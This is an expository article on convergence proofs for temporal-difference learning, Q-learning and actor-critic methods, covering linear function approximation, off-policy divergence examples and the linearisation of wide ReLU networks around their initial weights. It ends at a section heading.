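# Linearising neural networks in reinforcement learning: convergence proofs for temporal-difference and policy methods, and their limits

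## Value functions, policies and neural networks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from reward. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Large applications use neural networks, where one network may estimate how much reward lies ahead and another may choose the actions. Such systems have learned to play Go and to control robots. However, the standard algorithms do not guarantee that training converges, and sometimes the estimates grow without limit. In 2019 theorists began to prove convergence for very wide networks by replacing the network with its first-order expansion around its starting weights. Following those proofs requires a few definitions.

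### States, rewards and values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward R for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018) point out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this is a restriction on the state more than on the world, because the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

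The agent aims to maximise the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. Discounting makes later rewards count for less and keeps the infinite sum finite. For example, a constant reward of 1 adds up to 1/(1−γ).

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from starting in s and following π. Its Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in s and following π afterwards. Both satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that come next:

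V^π(s) = E[R + γV^π(s′)]

Q^π(s,a) = E[R + γQ^π(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π picks there.

Sutton and Barto's recycling robot makes a good small example. It collects empty cans in an office, and it has two states, battery high and battery low. Suppose that with a high battery it searches, which yields 3 cans on average and leaves the battery high three times in four. With a low battery it goes home to recharge, which yields nothing and always restores the battery. Take γ = 0.8. The Bellman equation becomes two linear equations:

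V(high) = 3 + 0.8 × [0.75 V(high) + 0.25 V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.8 V(high)

The solution is V(high) = 12.5 and V(low) = 10.

The Q-function also gives values for actions this policy never takes. Suppose the robot can also wait for someone to bring it a can, for a reward of 1 and no change in the battery. Then Q(high, wait) = 1 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 11, and Q(low, wait) = 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9. Suppose also that if the robot searches on a low battery, the battery dies three times in four, giving a reward of −3, and someone has to rescue and recharge the robot. Then Q(low, search) = 0.25 × (3 + 8) + 0.75 × (−3 + 10) = 8. These values are all lower than those of the policy's own actions, which are 12.5 on a high battery and 10 on a low one. A policy is optimal if no such one-step change improves it, so this policy is optimal.

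Two equations are easy to solve by hand, but real problems have far too many states for that, and the agent usually does not know the transition probabilities. The theory therefore works with the Bellman operator, which replaces a value estimate by the immediate reward plus γ times the estimate at the next state. The true value function is its only fixed point. Applying the operator to a table of guesses multiplies the largest error by at most γ, because errors at the next states enter only as an average multiplied by γ. Starting from zero everywhere, repeated application gives the robot's high state the values 3, 4.8, 6.36 and so on, rising towards 12.5. Nearly every convergence proof in this area relies on this reduction in error in some form.

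### Temporal-difference learning and the missing term

Temporal-difference (TD) learning pursues the same fixed point from experience alone. After a step from s to s′ with reward R, the learner computes the TD error

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

and moves V(s) by ηδ, where η is a small step size. The target R + γV(s′) is itself partly an estimate, a practice known as bootstrapping. The robot shows why the method can work. At the correct values, a search from the high state gives δ = +0.5 when the battery stays high and δ = −1.5 when it drops. Weighted three to one, these average to zero, so the correct values are where the updates balance.

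A table has a separate entry for each state. A neural network does not: it computes V(s;W) from a shared set of weights W, and a change made for one state moves the estimates at others. The update becomes

W ← W + η [R + γV(s′;W) − V(s;W)] ∇V(s;W)

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to W. It looks like gradient descent on the squared error ½δ². It isn't. The weights appear twice in δ, once in V(s;W) and once in the target, and the true descent step is

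W ← W + η δ [∇V(s;W) − γ∇V(s′;W)]

TD learning treats its target as a constant, although the target depends on the weights, and so omits the term γ∇V(s′;W) from the gradient (*Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning*, 2019). Sutton and Barto call such methods semi-gradient methods because they include only part of the gradient.

Restoring the omitted term gives a method that minimises the average of δ², which is the wrong objective. In the robot's high state, δ² averages 0.75 at the correct values, and all of it is noise from the battery. Minimising this average would move the estimates away from the correct values to reduce the noise, and in this example it would push the estimate for the low state above 10. The sensible quantity to minimise is the square of the average δ, but an unbiased estimate of its gradient needs two independent next states drawn from the same starting point, and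 ordinary experience supplies only one. The semi-gradient update avoids this "double sampling" problem, and Sutton and Barto add that it typically learns much faster.

However, the update is generally not the gradient of any function. Suppose state A leads to B, B to C, and C back to A, and a table stores a separate value for each state. The average change in V(A) depends on V(B), because B follows A, but the average change in V(B) does not depend on V(A). If these changes formed the gradient of some function, the two dependencies would be the same mixed second derivative of that function. They differ, so no such function exists.

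However, *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) shows that with fixed features the average update is an exact gradient when the chain of states is reversible, meaning that in the long run each transition occurs as often as its reverse. Every two-state chain is reversible, including the robot's, but the three-state cycle is not.

The usual analysis of gradient descent relies on an objective. Each small step lowers the objective on average, and the objective cannot fall below zero, so progress must level off. This argument does not apply to TD, which has no such objective. Each TD step can be viewed as a gradient step on a regression problem, fitting V(s;W) to the current target, but the problem changes after every step. A target network, a copy of the value network held fixed for a while to supply the targets, slows this change but does not eliminate it. Settai, Kozuno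 and Ito (2026) note in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* that the updates can oscillate or diverge even without sampling noise.

### Q-learning

So far the policy has stayed fixed and the task has been to evaluate it. Q-learning goes straight for the best policy. Its update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [R + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. In words: move the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action. If the robot lands in the low state, the target uses the value of recharging, 10, even if the robot then decides to wait.

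Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method. On-policy learning trains on states as often as the evaluated policy visits them, and off-policy learning trains on data with other frequencies. With a table, Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-function with probability 1, whatever policy gathers the data, provided that every state–action pair keeps receiving updates and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. With a network, this guarantee no longer holds. As in TD learning, the update multiplies the bracket by ∇Q(s,a;W) and omits the gradient of the target. In addition, the maximum makes the target a nonlinear function of the estimates, and the data do not match the policy whose values the network is learning.

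### Policy gradients, actors and critics

Another family of methods adjusts the policy directly. The policy has its own weights θ, and J(θ) is the expected discounted reward from a fixed starting state. Unlike the previous methods, these have a true objective, J, so the natural approach is gradient ascent.

At first sight that gradient looks out of reach. Changing the policy changes the actions, which is easy to account for, but it also changes which states the agent visits, and that effect depends on an environment the agent does not know. The policy gradient theorem disposes of the problem. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved it in this form:

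∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

Here d(s) is the sum of the probabilities of being in state s at each time step, discounted by γ per step. No derivative of d appears.

The proof starts from the fact that the value of a state is the policy's average of its Q-values. By the product rule, the gradient of the value is the sum of two terms. The first is the local term Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q^π(s,a). The second is the policy's average of ∇Q^π, which equals γ times the expected gradient of the value at the next state because rewards and transition probabilities do not depend on θ. The gradient of the value therefore satisfies a Bellman equation with the local term in place of the reward. Unrolling this equation from the starting state gives the theorem.

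For learning from samples, a second form is handier. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the sum over actions turns into an average over the actions the agent actually takes:

∇J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) × E[Q^π(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)]

The expectation weights states by (1−γ)d(s) and actions by the policy. The policy should make each action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. Only differences between Q-values in the same state matter, because the action probabilities there always sum to 1. Their gradients therefore sum to 0, and subtracting the same number from every Q-value in the state leaves the expectation unchanged. Subtracting V^π(s) gives the advantage of an action. For the robot on a low battery, recharging has advantage 0, waiting −1 and searching −2.

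The formula requires Q^π, which the agent does not know. The REINFORCE algorithm substitutes the reward that followed, which is right on average but noisy, so learning is slow. An actor–critic method substitutes a learned estimate. The actor is the learned policy, and the critic is the learned value function used to evaluate the actor's choices, usually trained by TD learning. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019) observe in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* that a neural critic trained this way may converge to a bad point or diverge, which biases the estimated policy gradient and can make the actor diverge too.

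### The network in the proofs

Most of the convergence proofs treat one simple network with a single hidden layer. Represent a state–action pair by a vector x of length 1 with d components. A network of width m then computes

Q(x;W) = (1/√m) Σ_r b_r max(0, W_r·x)

where r runs over the m hidden neurons. Each neuron takes the inner product of x with its own weight vector W_r and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This function, max(0, u), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output sign b_r is +1 or −1.

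In *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019) draw each sign b_r by a fair coin flip and each component of W_r from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Training changes only W, leaving the signs fixed. Wang and colleagues use the same network and explain that fixing the output layer restricts the network little, because scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive constant scales its output by the same constant, so W_r can absorb any change in the size of b_r. They also use this network for the actor, which chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(τ f(s,a;θ)), where f is the network's output and τ controls how sharply the policy favours the highest-scoring action.

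The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output at a moderate size, with variance 1/(2d), however wide the network is. The m terms of the sum have random signs and largely cancel, so their total has a typical size of order √m, which the factor offsets. The same factor appears in the gradient, which for neuron r is (b_r/√m) x if W_r·x is positive and zero if W_r·x is negative. A TD step therefore adds a small multiple of x to the weights of every active neuron and leaves the others unchanged, and each neuron moves less in a wider network.

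A convergence proof for such a network has to show that the updates settle, and how fast they do so in terms of the number of updates and the width m. It also has to bound the distance between the limit and the true Q-function, which a network of limited size may be unable to represent. Theorems do this for tables and for on-policy TD learning with fixed features, but the guarantee is lost with nonlinear value approximation. Cai and colleagues name three obstacles: the semi-gradient is biased, the error is a nonconvex function of the weights and may have poor stationary points, and the two together can cause divergence. In *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping*, van der Werf, Rozada and Marques (2026) still describe guarantees as scarce when sampled transitions, periodically refreshed targets and nonlinear approximators are combined. Settai and colleagues call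 the theory limited outside the linear case and the neighbourhood of the initial weights. Most of the neural proofs work in that neighbourhood and rely on a wide network being almost linear in its weights there.

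## Temporal-difference learning with fixed features

A linear value function gives every state s a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector φ(s), and estimates the value as a weighted sum of them:

V(s;w) = φ(s)·w

Training changes only the weight vector w. The features can depend on the state in any way, however nonlinear, as long as they stay fixed. The gradient of V(s;w) with respect to w is φ(s), so the TD update becomes

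w ← w + η [R + γφ(s′)·w − φ(s)·w] φ(s)

Near its initial weights, a wide network behaves almost like a linear function of fixed features, with the gradient of its output in place of φ. Both the guarantees and the failures of the fixed-feature case therefore carry over to the neural proofs.

### The projected fixed point

Applying the Bellman operator to a linear value function usually gives a function that no choice of weights can represent. The natural repair is to project it, which means replacing it by the closest function that the features can represent. Distance here is an average over states,

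‖V‖² = Σ_s μ(s) V(s)²

where μ(s) is the fraction of time that the evaluated policy spends in state s in the long run. Write F for the Bellman operator and Π for the projection. The projected fixed point is the representable function V̂ that satisfies V̂ = ΠFV̂.

On-policy TD learning comes to rest at exactly this function. Its average update is

g(w) = Σ_s μ(s) [(FV)(s) − V(s)] φ(s)

where V is the current estimate. The sum vanishes when the Bellman error FV − V is orthogonal to every feature under the frequencies μ, and the projection of such an error is zero.

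In the recycling robot example, the policy keeps the battery high 80% of the time, and the true values are 12.5 (high) and 10 (low). If the only feature is 1 when the battery is high and 0 when it is low, the estimate for the low state is always 0. The best available estimate for the high state is 12.5, but the TD fixed point satisfies V̂(high) = 3 + 0.8 × 0.75 × V̂(high), which gives 7.5. This estimate is too low because the bootstrapped target uses 0 instead of 10 as the value of the low state.

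### Why on-policy learning converges

The contraction argument for tables uses the largest error over all states, and it fails here because a projection can increase that error. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, solved this by using the averaged norm above.

Let (PV)(s) be the expected value of V at the state that follows s. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so (PV)(s)² is at most the expected square of V at the next state. Averaging both sides over s with the frequencies μ gives ‖PV‖² ≤ ‖V‖², because the next state has distribution μ whenever the current state does. Hence ‖PV‖ ≤ ‖V‖.

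After a Bellman update, two estimates V and U differ by γP(V − U), so the distance between them shrinks to at most γ times its previous value. Projection cannot increase this distance because, by Pythagoras, the squared length of a function equals the squared length of its projection plus that of the remainder. The combined map ΠF is therefore a γ-contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point.

TD learning never applies ΠF in full. It takes small noisy steps, so the proof also needs the average step to point the right way. Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, give a compact argument. Let w* be the weights of V̂, let ξ be the gap V̂ − V at the current state, and let ξ′ be the same gap at the next state. The inner product of g(w) with w* − w works out to E[ξ²] − γE[ξξ′]. Since ξ and ξ′ have the same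 distribution, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives E[ξξ′] ≤ E[ξ²], and so

(w* − w)·g(w) ≥ (1−γ) ‖V̂ − V‖²

The average update always has a positive component towards w*, which is larger when the estimates are further off. The analysis uses this property, called one-point monotonicity, where an analysis of gradient descent would use an objective function. The proofs for neural networks also depend on it.

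Tsitsiklis and Van Roy use the same fact to prove convergence with probability 1 along a single infinitely long trajectory. They assume linearly independent features and step sizes that sum to infinity but whose squares have a finite sum. A wide network with more weights than states violates the assumption of linear independence. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call this assumption inessential, since redundant features can be dropped. Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, reports that recent work proves convergence of linear TD learning with arbitrary features.

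On-policy TD learning can diverge when the value estimates are a nonlinear function of the parameters, even a smooth one. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed this with a three-state example that has zero rewards and one parameter, in which the vector of estimates traces an outward spiral as the parameter grows. The Bellman operator shrinks and rotates this vector, but the point on the spiral nearest to the result is further from the origin than the starting point, so the estimates diverge. They described the example as somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks can fail in the same way.

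### Accuracy and speed

At the projected fixed point, the error exceeds the smallest error the features allow by at most a constant factor:

‖V̂ − V^π‖ ≤ (1/√(1−γ²)) ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖

The bound follows from splitting the error on the left into V̂ − ΠV^π, which the features can represent, and ΠV^π − V^π, which is orthogonal to them. Since V̂ = ΠFV̂ and V^π = FV^π, the first piece equals ΠFV̂ − ΠFV^π, and by the contraction its length is at most γ times that of the whole error. The Pythagorean theorem then gives the factor 1/√(1−γ²). Adding the two lengths instead of their squares gives only 1/(1−γ), the factor in the 1997 theorem, where a footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with the improvement. At γ = 0.99 the two factors are about 7 and 100.

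For the robot with its single feature, the smallest possible error is √(0.2 × 10²) ≈ 4.5, and the TD solution's error is √(0.8 × 5² + 0.2 × 10²) ≈ 6.3. The ratio is 1.41, and the two upper bounds on it at γ = 0.8 are 1.67 and 5.

A variant called TD(λ) reduces the factor by mixing longer stretches of observed reward into the target. In the shorter paper *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give the looser factor as (1−λγ)/(1−γ). It falls to 1 at λ = 1, where the method no longer bootstraps, but they note that learning was faster in many experiments with λ below 1.

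Convergence with probability 1 says nothing about how long it takes, and Bhandari and colleagues supplied the rates. Assume feature vectors of length at most 1 and, to begin with, no sampling noise. The average update is never longer than 2‖V̂ − V‖. Combining this with one-point monotonicity shows that a step of size (1−γ)/4 lowers the squared distance ‖w* − w‖² by at least (1−γ)²/4 times ‖V̂ − V‖². Summing over T steps bounds the squared value error of the averaged weights by

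4‖w* − w₀‖² / ((1−γ)² T)

where w₀ is the starting point. With independent on-policy samples and step size 1/√T, the expected error is at most

(‖w* − w₀‖² + 2σ²) / ((1−γ) √T)

where σ² is the average squared length of an update at w*. This bound applies once T reaches (8/(1−γ))², which is 640,000 updates at γ = 0.99. Neither bound mentions the number of states or features, which is what makes the approach usable for wide networks. A faster rate of order 1/T is available, but both the bound and the step sizes then depend on the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ, and that can be tiny when features nearly duplicate each other.

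Each state in a real trajectory depends on the one before, so the samples are not independent. To handle such data, Bhandari and colleagues had to add a step to the algorithm that, after each update, projects w onto a ball of fixed radius containing w*. Their bounds also grow with the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the chain's state is nearly independent of where it started. According to *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024), later work obtained finite-time bounds without this projection.

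### Off-policy data

In a small example, two states alternate, 1→2→1, with zero rewards, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. Their features are 1 and 2, so with a single weight w the value estimates are w and 2w. All true values are 0, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

At state 1 the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w and the estimate is w, so the TD error is 0.8w. The feature is 1, and the update multiplies w by 1.08. At state 2 the target is 0.9w and the estimate is 2w, so the TD error is −1.1w. The feature is 2, and the update multiplies w by 1 − 0.22 = 0.78.

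Updating both states equally often, as on-policy data would, multiplies w by 0.93 in expectation, so w shrinks to the correct value. Updating only at state 1 multiplies w by 1.08 each time, so a weight of 1 grows to about 2,200 after 100 updates. Each increase in w raises the target by 1.8 times as much, and the updates at state 2 that would reduce w never happen.

If a fraction p of the updates falls on state 1, the expected factor per update is 1 + 0.1 × (3p − 2.2). It exceeds 1 when p is above 2.2/3, or about 73%. A smaller step size slows the growth without moving this threshold. With random updates at a step size of 0.1, the weight in a typical run grows only when p is above about 76%. The expected weight grows at a lower p because a few runs with many updates at state 1 dominate the average. For a general discount factor γ, the threshold for the expected weight is (4−2γ)/3, so no value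 of p makes this example diverge when γ is 0.5 or less.

The contraction proof fails because the inequality ‖PV‖ ≤ ‖V‖ need not hold when the next state has a different distribution from the current one. With almost all the weight on state 1, the function with values w and 2w has length close to |w|, but the expected next value at state 1 is 2w. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that for any fixed sampling distribution over at least two states, and a large enough discount factor, there is a Markov chain with zero rewards and a single feature on which TD learning diverges.

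Leemon Baird's counterexample of 1995 is the best-known case. In the form that Sutton and Barto use, it has seven states, eight weights and no rewards. The first six states have estimates 2w₁ + w₈, 2w₂ + w₈ and so on up to 2w₆ + w₈, and the seventh has w₇ + 2w₈. The evaluated policy always moves to the seventh state, but all seven states appear equally often in the data. If w₇ starts at 10 and every other weight at 1, the first six estimates are 3 and the seventh is 12. With γ = 0.99, the TD error at each of the first six states is 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88, so each update there raises w₈. Raising w₈ also raises the seventh estimate, which every state's target depends on. Only updates at the seventh state lower that estimate, and the TD error there is just −0.12. The weights grow without limit, even though the seven feature vectors are linearly independent and the weights can therefore represent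 any value function on these states, including the true one.

One can still ask how far the data may stray from the on-policy distribution before convergence fails. Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, answer this for unmodified TD learning. For each pair of neighbouring states, take the ratio of the forward to the backward transition probability. If these ratios differ by a factor of at most c between the evaluated chain and the chain that supplies the states, TD learning converges whenever

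γ < 2/(c+1)

The proof needs reversibility only for the chain that supplies the states. The bound is explicit but strict at common discount factors. The ratios may differ by about 22% at γ = 0.9 and by only 2% at γ = 0.99.

A lemma in the same paper does not require reversibility. For the two alternating states, it guarantees convergence for any choice of features as long as neither state receives more than 55% of the updates. This bound is conservative for features 1 and 2, where the true limit on state 1's share of the updates is 73%.

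### Linear Q-learning

In linear Q-learning, the features describe state–action pairs. As in any Q-learning, the data are usually off-policy, because the maximum in the target evaluates the greedy policy, which always takes the highest-valued action. Lee and Lim (2026) note in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that this update may have no projected fixed point, or more than one.

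A small example has both defects. One state has two actions, each of which gives reward r and returns to the state. The features are 1 and 2, so the Q-values are w and 2w. If γ = 0.9 and the data contain both actions equally often, the average update is proportional to 1.5r + 0.2w for positive w, where the maximum Q-value is 2w, and to 1.5r − 1.15w for negative w, where the maximum is w. If r = 1, both expressions are positive, so no fixed point exists and w grows without bound. If r = −1, the update vanishes at w = 7.5 and at w ≈ −1.3. Only the second point is stable, and w diverges from any start above 7.5.

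Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, found a condition that rules this out when a fixed policy gathers the data. In the corrected version of the paper, it requires that for every weight vector w and every direction v,

E[(φ(s,a)·v)²] ≥ 2(1+ε)γ² E[(φ(s,a_w)·v)²]

for some fixed ε > 0. Here a is the action that the data-gathering policy takes and a_w is the greedy action under w. In words, the data must cover every direction in feature space better than any greedy policy would, with a margin that grows with γ. Linear Q-learning then converges with probability 1 to a projected fixed point.

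The condition is very restrictive. If all features have the same length, the total over all directions is the same on both sides, and the inequality can hold only for γ < 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The condition also requires γ below 0.71 when there is a single action, although the maximum then has no effect and on-policy TD learning converges for every γ, so it is sufficient but far from necessary. Melo and colleagues write that it "will seldom be met in practice".

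More recent work lets the data-gathering policy change during learning. Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights of linear Q-learning stay bounded if the policy mixes a little random exploration with a softmax over the current Q-values, which are divided by the size of the weights once the weights are large. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$*, added a rate at which the expected squared length of the weights falls to a constant level. Their result doesn't require a target network, replay buffer or projection onto a ball. In the one-state example with r = 1, this kind of policy almost always takes the second action once w is positive. The average update is then close to 2 − 0.4w, which is zero at w = 5, where the second action gets its true value of 10. The problem is nearly on-policy again because the data closely follow the greedy policy.

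Even when the weights stay bounded, they can fail to converge or converge to the wrong solution. In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) constructed a problem with two weights in which the features represent the optimal Q-function exactly, yet the projected equation has two solutions under the greedy policy, and also under policies of Meyn's kind that are close enough to greedy. In a simulation of ten runs started from the same weights, nine converged to one solution and one headed towards another.

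Lee and Lim give a test that can certify convergence for a particular problem. Each greedy policy turns the average Q-learning step into multiplication by a matrix, and the matrix changes whenever the greedy actions do. If long products of these matrices shrink in every possible order, the averaged iteration converges to a unique fixed point. The test is stricter than necessary because training produces only some of these orders.

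Another remedy is to restrict the approximation. Wang uses two maps, one from coefficients to a Q-function and one back, and requires that neither can increase the largest error. The contraction property used for tabular Q-functions then still holds, even with a fixed data-gathering policy. One application trains only the output layer of a pretrained network and freezes the rest. However, such averaging maps exclude most feature sets, including the gradient features of a network near its initial weights, because those gradients take both signs.

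### What the features would have to satisfy

The literature on reinforcement learning in large state spaces asks what the features must satisfy for learning to work. Its strongest standard assumption is the linear Markov decision process, which Jin and co-authors studied. It requires both the rewards and the transition probabilities to be linear in known features:

r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·ρ and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·ψ(s′)

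where r(s,a) is the expected reward, and the vector ρ and the vectors ψ(s′) may be unknown. For any function V of the next state, the Bellman update is then

r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) = φ(s,a)·[ρ + γ Σ_s′ ψ(s′) V(s′)]

The right-hand side is linear in φ even if V is not, so the Q-function of every policy is also linear in φ. The tabular setting is the special case with one feature per state–action pair.

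Bellman completeness is weaker than the linear Markov decision process assumption. It requires the Bellman operator to map every function in the class to a function in the class, but doesn't restrict what the operator does to other functions. For example, suppose the only feature is the constant 1 and every reward is 1. The operator maps the constant c to 1 + γc, which is also constant, so the class is complete for any transition probabilities. In a linear Markov decision process with that feature, the next state would need to have the same distribution for every current state and action.

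Under completeness, the projection leaves F's output unchanged, so ΠF equals F on the class. F multiplies the largest error by at most γ whatever the data distribution, provided the data cover every direction in feature space. Repeated regression on bootstrapped targets therefore converges off-policy, even with a maximum in the target.

This guarantee does not extend to TD learning itself, which takes one small step towards each target instead of solving the regression. TD learning diverges with Baird's features even though they can represent every function on the seven states, which makes the class complete. This matters for very wide networks, which can also fit almost any values on a finite set of states. Repeated regression can also diverge where TD learning converges. Lee and Lim give an example with features 1 and −10 and 99% of the data on the first state. Repeated regression multiplies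 the weight by about −4 each time, while the averaged Q-learning update with η = 0.1 reaches the fixed point in one step.

Adding features can also destroy completeness. In the two-state example with zero rewards, the class that contains only the zero function is complete. Adding the feature with values 1 and 2 makes it incomplete, because the Bellman operator maps the estimates w and 2w to 1.8w and 0.9w, which no weight produces unless w = 0. A richer class approximates the true value function at least as well, but it can behave worse under bootstrapping.

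The weakest assumption is realisability, which requires only that the true value function lies in the class. The two-state example satisfies it, but the weights still diverge when most updates fall on state 1. Mehta and Meyn's example also satisfies it, and its weights stay bounded, but the projected equation has two solutions. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) concludes that linear approximation alone does not make repeated projected updates stable, and that existing guarantees also assume completeness, a linear Markov decision process, or conditions on the features and the sampling.

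With a fixed data set, learning the value function can be impossible for any algorithm, even with realisable features and plenty of data. Suppose state A leads to state B with no reward, and B returns to itself for ever with an unknown reward r at each step. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 9r at A and 10r at B. If A has the feature 0.9 and B has the feature 1, the weight w = 10r represents the value function exactly, whatever r is. Now suppose the data consist entirely of transitions from A. These data cover the single feature well, but every transition has a reward of 0 and ends in B, so the Bellman equation at A is 0.9w = 0.9w, which holds for every w. No algorithm can recover r from these data, however many transitions they contain. Completeness would exclude this example, because the Bellman operator turns the zero function into 0 at A and r at B, and no weight represents that unless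 r = 0.

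## Linearising a network around its initial weights

The fixed-feature results carry over to a neural network only while its weights stay in a region where the output is nearly linear in the weights. The proofs therefore have to show that the weights stay in that region throughout training.

### The linearised network and its kernel

Let W(0) be the initial weights. The linearised network is the first-order expansion

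Q_lin(x;W) = Q(x;W(0)) + ∇Q(x;W(0))·(W − W(0))

The gradient ∇Q(x;W(0)) has one component per weight, and these components are the tangent features. They depend on the input x but not on W, so the gradient is a fixed feature vector. Training adjusts the displacement W − W(0). The first term, Q(x;W(0)), is a fixed function of x and causes no difficulty for the theory, because the TD error is the same as that of an ordinary linear learner whose reward is R + γQ(x′;W(0)) − Q(x;W(0)).

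For the two-layer ReLU network, the gradient at the initial weights gives neuron r the tangent features

(b_r/√m) 1{W_r(0)·x > 0} x

where the indicator 1{...} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A network with d = 10 and m = 10,000 has 100,000 such features. The output of a ReLU neuron is its slope times its input, so the constant terms in the expansion cancel and leave

Q_lin(x;W) = (1/√m) Σ_r b_r 1{W_r(0)·x > 0} W_r·x

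The formula for the real network is the same, except that the indicator uses W_r instead of W_r(0). The two networks therefore differ only at neurons that have switched on or off since initialisation.

A TD step at input x with error δ moves the weights of the linearised network by ηδ∇Q(x;W(0)). The estimate at another input x′ then changes by ηδΘ(x,x′), where

Θ(x,x′) = ∇Q(x;W(0))·∇Q(x′;W(0))

is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and co-authors introduced in 2018. It measures how much of a correction at one input carries over to another. In the two-layer network it equals x·x′ times the share of neurons that are active on both inputs. A randomly drawn W_r(0) is active on both with probability (π−φ)/(2π), where φ is the angle between them. In a very wide network the kernel is therefore 1/2 for an input with itself, 1/6 for two inputs 60 degrees apart and 0 for two inputs at right angles.

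Suppose gradient descent on the squared error fits fixed targets at two inputs 60 degrees apart. If the errors at the two inputs are equal, each correction helps the other, and the errors shrink at a rate proportional to 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the errors are equal and opposite, the corrections partly cancel, and the rate is proportional to 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. The error in the average of the two predictions therefore shrinks at twice the rate of the error in their difference. TD learning uses the same kernel, but its targets change as the network learns.

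### Why width makes the approximation good

The expansion holds only near W(0). *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) gives an intuition for why the network can still learn there. When a network has very many weights, a small change in them can cause a large change in the output.

In the two-layer network, the length of the tangent feature vector is the square root of the share of active neurons, about 0.71 at any width. Moving the weights a total distance B in the best direction therefore changes the linearised output by about 0.71B. The distance that training needs does not grow with the width m, so in a wider network each neuron moves less and a smaller share of them switch between active and inactive.

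Suppose d = 10, the input has length 1, the total movement is B = 1, and every neuron moves the same distance, B/√m. Equal movement is a reasonable first approximation because a single TD step moves all active neurons equally far.

At m = 100, each neuron moves by 0.1. Its inner product with the input changes by at most 0.1, so the inner product can change sign only if it started between −0.1 and 0.1. The starting values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, and about 25% of them lie in this range. An inner product that changes sign ends up at most 0.1 beyond zero, so its neuron adds at most 0.1/√100 = 0.01 to the gap between the real and the linearised output. Together, 25 such neurons add at most 0.25.

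At m = 10,000, each neuron moves by 0.01, and about 250 of them (2.5%) can change sign. Each of these adds at most 0.01/√10,000 = 0.0001 to the gap between the network and its linearisation, so the gap is at most 0.025.

In this picture, the gap is at most B times the share of neurons that can change sign. This bound is roughly 0.8√d B²/√m, so it is a tenth as large for a network 100 times as wide. The true gap is usually smaller, because not every neuron that can change sign does, and the random signs b_r make the contributions partly cancel.

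Training need not spread the movement evenly, and Cai and colleagues prove a bound that does not assume it. For any weights within distance B of W(0), the squared gap, averaged over inputs and initial weights, is at most

4c₁B³/√m

where c₁ is a constant. The proof has two steps. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the squared gap by 4B² times the share of neurons that can change sign, and that share is on average at most c₁B/√m. The price of generality is a slower rate: the squared gap falls like 1/√m, whereas with an even spread it falls like 1/m. If inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in ten dimensions, c₁ is about 2.6. With B = 1 the bound then allows a typical gap of 1.02 at m = 100 and 0.32 at m = 10,000, compared with 0.25 and 0.025 above.

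The bound also needs an assumption about the inputs. How far a neuron moves can depend on its initial weights, so the proof cannot treat the two as independent and relies on the randomness of the inputs instead. Cai and colleagues assume that for every vector w of length 1, the probability that |w·x| is at most τ is no more than c₀τ, for some constant c₀. No distribution on a finite set of inputs satisfies this, because any input with positive probability is at right angles to some w, and for that w the condition fails at τ = 0.

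After every update, the algorithm projects W back onto the ball of radius B around the initial weights, so the same bound holds throughout training. The convergence proof can then treat each neural update as a linear one plus a small error.

The guarantee is weaker for deeper networks. In a network with H layers, Cai and colleagues bound the change in the gradient within the ball by a term of order B^(1/3) H^(5/2) / m^(1/6), up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, halving the bound requires a network 64 times as wide.

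### Scaling the output instead

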